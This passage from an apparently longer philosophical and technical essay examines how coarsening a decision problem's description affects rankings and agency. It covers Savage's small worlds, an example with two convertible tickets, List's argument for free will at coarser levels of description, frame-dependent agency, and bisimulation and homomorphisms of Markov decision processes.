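In Savage's counterexample, the grand-world state is a random point (x, y) in a square, and the small world records only x. The person receives either nothing or some multiple of a prize worth h(x, y). The true distribution of x is uniform, but the distribution that fits the person's preferences is denser where the average of h over y is higher.

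### Two tickets for a convertible

A case with two states shows how this can reverse a decision, although it is too small to satisfy Savage's postulates, which require infinitely many states. Suppose Jones may take one of two free tickets. Ticket A wins a convertible if the summer is dry, and ticket B wins the same car if the summer is wet. He thinks a dry summer has probability 0.4. The convertible is worth 6 to him in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0 in either case:

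| | dry (0.4) | wet (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **ticket A** | convertible in the dry: 6 | no car: 0 |
| **ticket B** | no car: 0 | convertible in the wet: 2 |

Ticket A is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and ticket B is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If we merge the two worlds with a convertible, B looks better whatever positive value we give to "convertible", because ticket A gives him the car with probability 0.4 and ticket B with probability 0.6.

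Savage's Q repairs the ranking by changing the probabilities. The convertible's expected utility is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, so Q gives a dry summer the probability 0.4 × 6 ÷ 3.6 = 2/3. In the coarse table, ticket A then has the correct expected utility of 2/3 × 3.6 = 2.4, and ticket B has the correct 1/3 × 3.6 = 1.2. But Jones's real probability for a dry summer is still 0.4. If he used 2/3 elsewhere, he would accept a bet that gains 1 unit of utility in a dry summer and loses 1 in a wet one, because he would calculate its expected utility as 1/3 when it is really −0.2.

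Refining the coarse table with R shows what information is missing. The coarse world "convertible" has two detailed versions and "no car" has one, so there are two right inverses and four columns:

| | A wins, dry version | A wins, wet version | B wins, dry version | B wins, wet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ticket A** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **ticket B** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The coarse probabilities fix only the totals, 0.4 for the first two columns and 0.6 for the last two. In Jones's case, the four probabilities are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6, which makes A better. If ticket A won only in wet summers and B only in dry ones, the probabilities would be 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Ticket A would be worth 0.8 and ticket B 3.6, so B would be better. The coarse table and its probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the ranking.

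### When the ranking must survive

The simplest guarantee is that utility is constant within each coarse world, as it was in the snack table. Every option then keeps its whole distribution of utilities, not only its expected utility. The coarsest description that meets this condition merges all worlds of equal utility, which amounts to replacing each world with its utility.

For expected utility, a weaker condition is enough. Let P_a(v) be the probability that option a leads to coarse world v, and let m_a(v) be the expected utility of the detailed world when it does. The expected utility of a is the sum of P_a(v) × m_a(v) over all v. If m_a(v) is the same for every option that can lead to v, we can use it as the utility of v without changing any option's expected utility. Jones's tickets don't meet this condition, because a convertible won with A is worth 6 and one won with B is worth 2.

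An ordinary lottery satisfies this condition. Savage considers numbered tickets drawn from a drum, where the numbers affect a person's life only through the rules of the lottery. If a drum decided which of Jones's tickets won, independently of the summer, the convertible would be worth 3.6 on average with either ticket. With winning chances of 0.4 and 0.6, ticket A would be worth 1.44 and ticket B 2.16, so the coarse table's ranking of B above A would be correct.

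An approximate guarantee also holds if the utility of each coarse world is within ε of the utility of all its detailed versions. Coarsening then changes each option's expected utility by at most ε, so two options keep their ranking if their coarse expected utilities differ by more than 2ε. If Jones values "convertible" at 4, then ε is 2 and B's apparent lead is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. This is less than 2ε = 4, so the ranking is not guaranteed.

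Replacing a coarse world by its average value is safe only for someone who maximises expected utility. *Risk writ large* discusses another rule, risk-weighted expected utility, which starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Choosing r(p) = p² makes a person cautious. Suppose an option gives 10 half the time and otherwise leads to a coarse world containing an even chance of 10 or 0. In full detail, the option gives 10 with probability 3/4, so it is worth (3/4)² × 10 = 5.625. If we first value the coarse world by itself, we get (1/2)² × 10 = 2.5, and the whole option is then worth 2.5 + (1/2)² × 7.5 = 4.375. A certain 5 is therefore worse than the option in the first calculation but better in the second. This problem, too, is avoided if utility is constant within each coarse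 world.

### Refinement as a response

James Joyce refines the decision problem by adding distinctions to the coarse outcomes and checking whether the choice changes. Recording the weather reverses Jones's choice of ticket, but recording the colour of the car as well changes nothing if he doesn't care about colour.

According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also argues that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory fails because it doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. The paper responds with a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models, which represent what would happen if somebody intervened to change one part of a situation.

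Cartesian frames make one step of refinement precise. R° lists every way of filling in the details that is consistent with the coarse table, which shows where further probabilities are needed. Some conclusions hold whatever probabilities the new columns have. For example, an option that ensures a property in the coarse table still ensures it after refinement.

C° doesn't supply the probabilities that would settle the choice between Jones's tickets. It also doesn't add options, though a closer look at a decision often reveals some. Jones might realise that he could hire a convertible for the holiday, but that option would be a new row, which no column of R can provide. Similarly, the machine's six options become four when we forget the heat, and there are still only four after refinement.

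To write down R, you also have to know the detailed versions of every coarse world, and a person in a large world may not know them. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

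Savage doubted that people would often mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm. But he admitted he couldn't see how to verify his condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously", and took this as a reason for caution. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, requires less of a small world. He sees it as a framework that people construct for making judgments, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares the decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. Such an argument may not be convincing, and for Jones's tickets it isn't, because in a pure game of chance the value of the prize doesn't depend on which ticket wins.

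## Other accounts of whether agency depends on the level of description

Coarsening a frame can merge options but cannot add any, because the rows of its table list all the agent's options from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues' most basic assumption is that an agent can freely choose from a set of acts. The philosopher Christian List, by contrast, thinks a coarser description can contain choices that the finer one lacks, and he uses this to argue that people could have free will even if physics is deterministic.

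### Choices that appear at a coarser level

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) responds to the argument that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. Its premises are that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and that in a deterministic world nobody could have done otherwise, because the past and the laws of physics allow only one future. Some philosophers take "she could have done otherwise" to mean only that she would have succeeded if she had tried. List finds this too weak, since someone with a deep obsession may be incapable of trying, even though she would succeed if she did. He therefore accepts the first premise in its strong form and rejects the second. He argues that several actions may be possible for the agent even though determinism allows only one physically possible future.

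To show this, he describes the world at two levels. A physical history assigns a complete physical state to every moment, and the laws determine which histories are possible. The laws are deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree afterwards. A function σ sends each physical state to an agential state, which describes people and their surroundings in psychological terms. Different arrangements of neurons can realise the same intention, so σ sends many physical states to the same agential state. Applying σ at every moment turns a physical history into an agential one, much as coarsening a frame applies p to every cell. An action is possible for the agent at some moment if she performs it in an agential history that matches the actual one up to that moment.

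Two histories and two moments are enough for an example:

| | Eight o'clock | Nine o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| **first history, physical** | x₁ | y₁ |
| **second history, physical** | x₂ | y₂ |
| **first history, agential** | undecided | tea |
| **second history, agential** | undecided | coffee |

The physical histories never share a state, so they never branch. But σ maps both x₁ and x₂ to "undecided", so the agential histories agree at eight o'clock and differ at nine. Both tea and coffee are therefore possible for her at eight.

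The branching disappears again under a σ whose coarse states record only that she is drinking something at nine. The same system can therefore be deterministic in full detail, indeterministic at a coarser grain, and deterministic at a still coarser one. List needs a reason to prefer the middle grain, and he finds it in scientific practice. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he argues that we may provisionally accept something as real if our best explanations require it and it is compatible with the rest of science. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by assuming that they choose among several options, so he accepts those options as real. He admits that a successful deterministic psychology would refute him.

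This standard excludes some systems. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers a chess computer that compares all legal moves and picks the best by some measure. We can describe it equally well without any choices, as a rule that assigns each position exactly one next position, so he doesn't attribute free will to it. He treats a thermostat the same way. An AI system could qualify if it were so complex that nobody could explain it in practice without treating it as a choosing agent. A Cartesian frame doesn't include such a standard. We can write a table for the chess computer whose rows are its legal moves, but the table doesn't show whether the computer really chooses among them.

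#### Who owns the branching?

We can also put the tea drinker into a frame. Physics gives her no choice, so let her have one option, and let the environment determine the physical state at eight:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **her only option** | first physical history | second physical history |

If we coarsen the worlds with σ, the two cells become "undecided, then tea" and "undecided, then coffee". There is still only one row, so she is a bystander at both levels of description. To give her the choice between tea and coffee, we would have to transpose the table and treat the physical state at eight as her option, and no coarsening does that.

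To use a frame, we therefore have to say whether the branching belongs to the agent or to the environment, and we can't determine this from the branching of histories alone. For example, a tossed coin's coarse state "in the air" may be compatible with both heads and tails, even if the coin's exact motion determines the result, but nobody would say that the coin chooses.

List recognises this problem. He mentions that one could also require that the agent would succeed if she tried, which rules out outcomes merely compatible with her state. His later definition of free will requires alternative possibilities, but also that the agent acts on goals and beliefs and that these cause its actions. He also distinguishes what an agent can do from what is rational for it to do. On this view, Martin Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but his refusal was not a fluke, because only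 refusing fitted his convictions.

Whether a state meets List's condition about causes depends on the grain at which it is described. List counts a mental state as a cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it and would also have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose someone raises her arm to vote yes. If she hadn't intended to vote yes, she wouldn't have raised it. But if her neurons had been in a slightly different state, that state might still have realised the same intention, and she would still have raised her arm. The intention therefore meets the condition, but the exact neural state does not. In a frame, by contrast, an agent controls a property at a coarse grain exactly when it controls the corresponding property at the fine grain.

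#### Which past do we hold fixed?

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that List changes which facts about the past he holds fixed without saying so. Suppose the physical state at eight was x₁. For the woman to have coffee at nine, either that state or the laws would have had to be different. In the consequence argument, the best-known argument that free will is incompatible with determinism, Peter van Inwagen assumes that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws, and concludes that nobody has a choice about what follows from them. Some philosophers reject one of these assumptions and accept that this is a drawback of their view. According to the paper, List has to reject one of them too, but doesn't explain why this should be less of a drawback for his view.

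The paper compares List's model to a video game. A player is in game state A and thinks she can bring about either B or B*. Two strings of code can produce A. The first always leads to B, and the second always leads to B*. If she learns that the game is running on the first string, she should conclude that she never had a genuine alternative to B and only thought she did because she didn't know the code.

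List replies that this kind of objection only restates what he already accepts, that the world is deterministic at the physical level. Whether the agential level is deterministic depends on whether agential states fix later agential states, and in his model they don't. He adds that there may be no lowest level at which to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, he argues that van Inwagen makes a category mistake by mixing physical and agential descriptions.

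The critics reply that it makes sense to ask whether someone has a choice about a physical fact. For example, someone may have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider, because she can press the button that puts it there. One can therefore state the consequence argument entirely in physical terms. If nobody has a choice about the physical facts, and these fix the agential ones, nobody has a choice about the agential facts either.

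Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, takes a more formal approach. List had said that one could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level. Gebharter tries to show this with a simple probabilistic model, using assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

The agential histories in List's example do branch, so the disagreement is mainly about what "could" means. List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" some set of facts. People can't fly in view of human anatomy, but they can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise doesn't mean "in view of the position of every particle". This seems right about how people talk, but it is less clear that it answers the critics, because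 the player who has read the code knows something that should affect her deliberation. List has to show that the coarse facts are the right ones to hold fixed, even for someone who knows the finer ones.

*Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) gives some independent support for taking coarse levels seriously. It treats the agential system as a factor system of the physical one, meaning that it results from merging states. Such a system can have symmetries that the physical one lacks, and the paper suggests that these may help explain why patterns in beliefs and intentions are real and don't just reflect our ignorance of the physical details. But extra symmetries don't always support a coarse description, since some of those in Abramsky's two-valued quantum tables correspond to nothing in physics.

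### Is a thermostat an agent?

List thinks there are good and bad reasons for describing a system as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer always depends on a choice that is in some sense arbitrary. They write from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to make decisions that achieve a goal. Their "reference frame" isn't a table of options and environments. It is a set of four commitments, one for each condition that they think a system must meet to be an agent:

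| Condition | What we have to decide first |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | where to draw the boundary |
| It is the source of its own actions | which causal variables to consider |
| It has a goal | which goals count as meaningful |
| It adapts its behaviour to its inputs | which changes in behaviour count |

For the first condition, they borrow an example from Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may use it as part of herself or treat it as an object, so we can draw the boundary on either side of the stick. The choice matters because in reinforcement learning even the best policy can depend on where the boundary lies. For the second condition, they cite work on finding agents in causal models, where the same situation may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.

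Goals are even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what a system's goal is, or whether it has one. We need some further principle, such as preferring the simplest explanation.

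The fourth condition has a close parallel in Cartesian frames. Abel and colleagues say that a policy that always responds to the same input with the same action can be called adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive, because the policy itself never changes. Suppose a person's only option is to take an umbrella exactly when it rains. Her behaviour varies with the weather, but she can't do anything else. In Garrabrant's sense she observes rain, because an agent with one option observes everything. If we add the option of taking the umbrella exactly when it is sunny, she no longer observes rain, even though she carries out the original policy in the same way. To observe rain, she would also need the options of always taking the umbrella and never taking it.

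Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition and a proof for later. Their argument supports the claim that we have to specify a reference frame before we can say whether something is an agent. It doesn't show that every system is an agent in some reasonable frames and not in others. Some of their claims cover "nearly all" systems, but for the source of action they claim only that the choice of variables matters in some cases. A particular system could meet all four conditions under every sensible choice.

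*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that the view of Abel and colleagues makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead distinguishes three ordered classes of information processing and proposes that only systems capable of the highest class can be agents. The view does have the consequence the paper objects to, but it isn't clear that this refutes it. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is an objective fact once we choose the frame. The word "arbitrary" is the bigger problem, because physicists know how to convert speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a rule for converting judgments about agency.

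They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help us choose a frame, which brings them closer to List, though he would go further. Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List takes such success as evidence of agency, not its definition, just as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

A Cartesian frame assumes a boundary and a set of options, which settles the first two commitments, but it doesn't include goals, which are the third. It also gives a partial rule for converting between descriptions that draw the boundary differently. If we move the boundary so that the stick belongs to the environment, the person without the stick is a subagent of the person with it, and the person with the stick can ensure everything that the person without it can.

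### When two states of a process count as one

For an agent that acts repeatedly, computer scientists have a stricter test of sameness. They often describe such an agent by a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted a test called bisimulation to these processes. It allows us to sort states into blocks, and treat each block as a single state, only if any two states in a block satisfy two conditions for every action:

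- the action earns the same reward in both states;
- the action has the same total probability of leading into each block.

Take a robot that can be in a hall, in a closet or at its charging dock. It can choose "go" or "wait", and the closet door is locked:

| State | Reward for either action | "Go" leads to | "Wait" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hall** | 0 | dock | hall |
| **closet** | 0 | closet | closet |
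| **dock** | 1 | dock | dock |

Suppose we draw a Cartesian frame for a single step and record only the reward. "Go" and "wait" both give 0 in the hall, and both give 0 in the closet. Each table collapses to a single cell, so the frames are equivalent, and "go" duplicates "wait" even in the hall.

Bisimulation separates the two rooms. We begin by grouping states with the same rewards, which puts the hall and the closet in one block and the dock in another. The action "go" leads from the hall into the dock's block, but from the closet back into its own, so we have to split the first block. Each state is now in its own block, so we can't merge any. If somebody unlocks the closet, so that "go" leads from there to the dock, the two rooms stay in one block. The reduced process then has two states, "at the dock" and "not at the dock".

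The test also uses probabilities. Suppose "go" gets the robot to the dock nine times in ten from the hall, but only eight times in ten from the unlocked closet, because the door sticks more often. Then the two rooms have to stay separate. In a frame with one column for "door opens" and one for "door sticks", both rooms would have the same table, since a frame records which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities.

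A frame can represent later steps if its options are whole policies and its worlds are whole sequences of rewards. In the version with the locked closet, the robot can get the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, … from the hall by going to the dock immediately, but from the closet it can only get zeros, so the two frames aren't equivalent. The earlier frames didn't show this difference because their worlds ended after one step. Bisimulation can detect the difference without listing every policy and sequence, which soon becomes impossible for longer tasks, and it produces a smaller process that we can keep using.

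#### Relabelling the actions

Bisimulation compares actions by name, which can make it too strict. Suppose someone has wired the controls in the unlocked closet backwards, so that "wait" takes the robot to the dock and "go" leaves it where it is. The robot has the same prospects in both rooms, but bisimulation still distinguishes them because "go" has different effects in each. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto solved this with homomorphisms of Markov decision processes, which can relabel the actions differently in each state.

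A homomorphism consists of a function f that sends each state to a state of a smaller process and, for each state s, a function g_s that sends the actions available in s to those available in f(s). All these functions are surjective. Write R and P for the rewards and probabilities of the original process, and R′ and P′ for those of the smaller one. For every state s, action a and state v of the smaller process,

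R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a), and

P′(v | f(s), g_s(a)) = the sum of P(t | s, a) over all states t with f(t) = v.

For the robot, f maps both rooms to "not at the dock". g_s keeps the action names unchanged in the hall and swaps them in the closet. Biextensional equivalence also doesn't depend on the names of options, but it uses one relabelling for the whole table.

These conditions guarantee that merged states are equally good for the agent. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. Suppose merged states have the same best expected total reward when n steps remain. With n + 1 steps left, any action in one of them has a counterpart in the other that earns the same reward now and leads to equally good states with the same probabilities, so the best totals are again equal. We can therefore plan in the smaller process and translate the result back. If the best plan for the smaller process uses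 action b in f(s), the agent in s takes any action that g_s maps to b.

Coarsening a frame has no such guarantee. We may merge any worlds we like, and merging the two worlds in which Jones wins a convertible made the worse ticket look better. Bisimulation and homomorphisms rule out merges that would change the value of a state, but they require the rewards and the exact probabilities, which a frame does not. A tiny difference can also prevent them from merging two states. For example, two rooms can't be merged if the door of one sticks once more in a million attempts than the door of the other.

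Another advantage of bisimulation is that every finite process has a single coarsest partition that passes the test. If two partitions pass, we can merge all blocks that overlap, and the result also passes. We therefore never have to choose between different ways of simplifying the process as far as possible.

Where frames and List's account differ, these tests match frames. A homomorphism may merge two actions with the same reward and the same chances of reaching each block, such as "go" and "wait" at the dock, but it never gives the agent an action that has no counterpart in the original process. It also leaves the boundary between agent and environment unchanged, so nothing in these tests corresponds to a subagent.

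### Worlds made of features

Stuart Armstrong translated Cartesian frames into what he calls generalised models. In these models, a world is an assignment of values to features, such as the temperature of a room or whether somebody is in it, rather than just an element of a set. A model also specifies which combinations of values are possible and can assign probabilities to them. A morphism relates the worlds of one model to the worlds of another in a way that respects the probabilities.

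Garrabrant's walker example shows what the features add. Her eight worlds are the combinations of three features: the colour she thinks of, whether she goes out, and whether there are bears. Forgetting her thoughts means dropping the colour feature, so that "green, home, safe" and "red, home, safe" both correspond to "home, safe". A morphism between generalised models can express this directly, but Garrabrant has to change the set of worlds first, with p°, because a morphism between Cartesian frames can't express it. For someone who cares about bears only if the walker goes out, the bear feature can have no value whenever she stays home, which gives the six worlds of Garrabrant's other coarsening.

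The probabilities carry over too. If the chance of bears is one in ten when the colour is recorded, it is still one in ten when the colour is left out, because the probability of each coarse world is the sum of the probabilities of its detailed versions.

But the features of the outcome aren't enough to recover a frame. The weather depends on whether the person takes an umbrella in G but not in C₁, yet both frames have the same four worlds, with the same two features, umbrella and weather. To tell the frames apart, a generalised model needs two more features, one for the option and one for the environment, and it must allow only the combinations that occur in the table. For example, the environment "rain follows the umbrella" would occur with "umbrella, rain" and "no umbrella, sun", but not with "no umbrella, rain". The list of options then becomes one feature among others, and somebody still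 has to specify that the agent chooses this feature.
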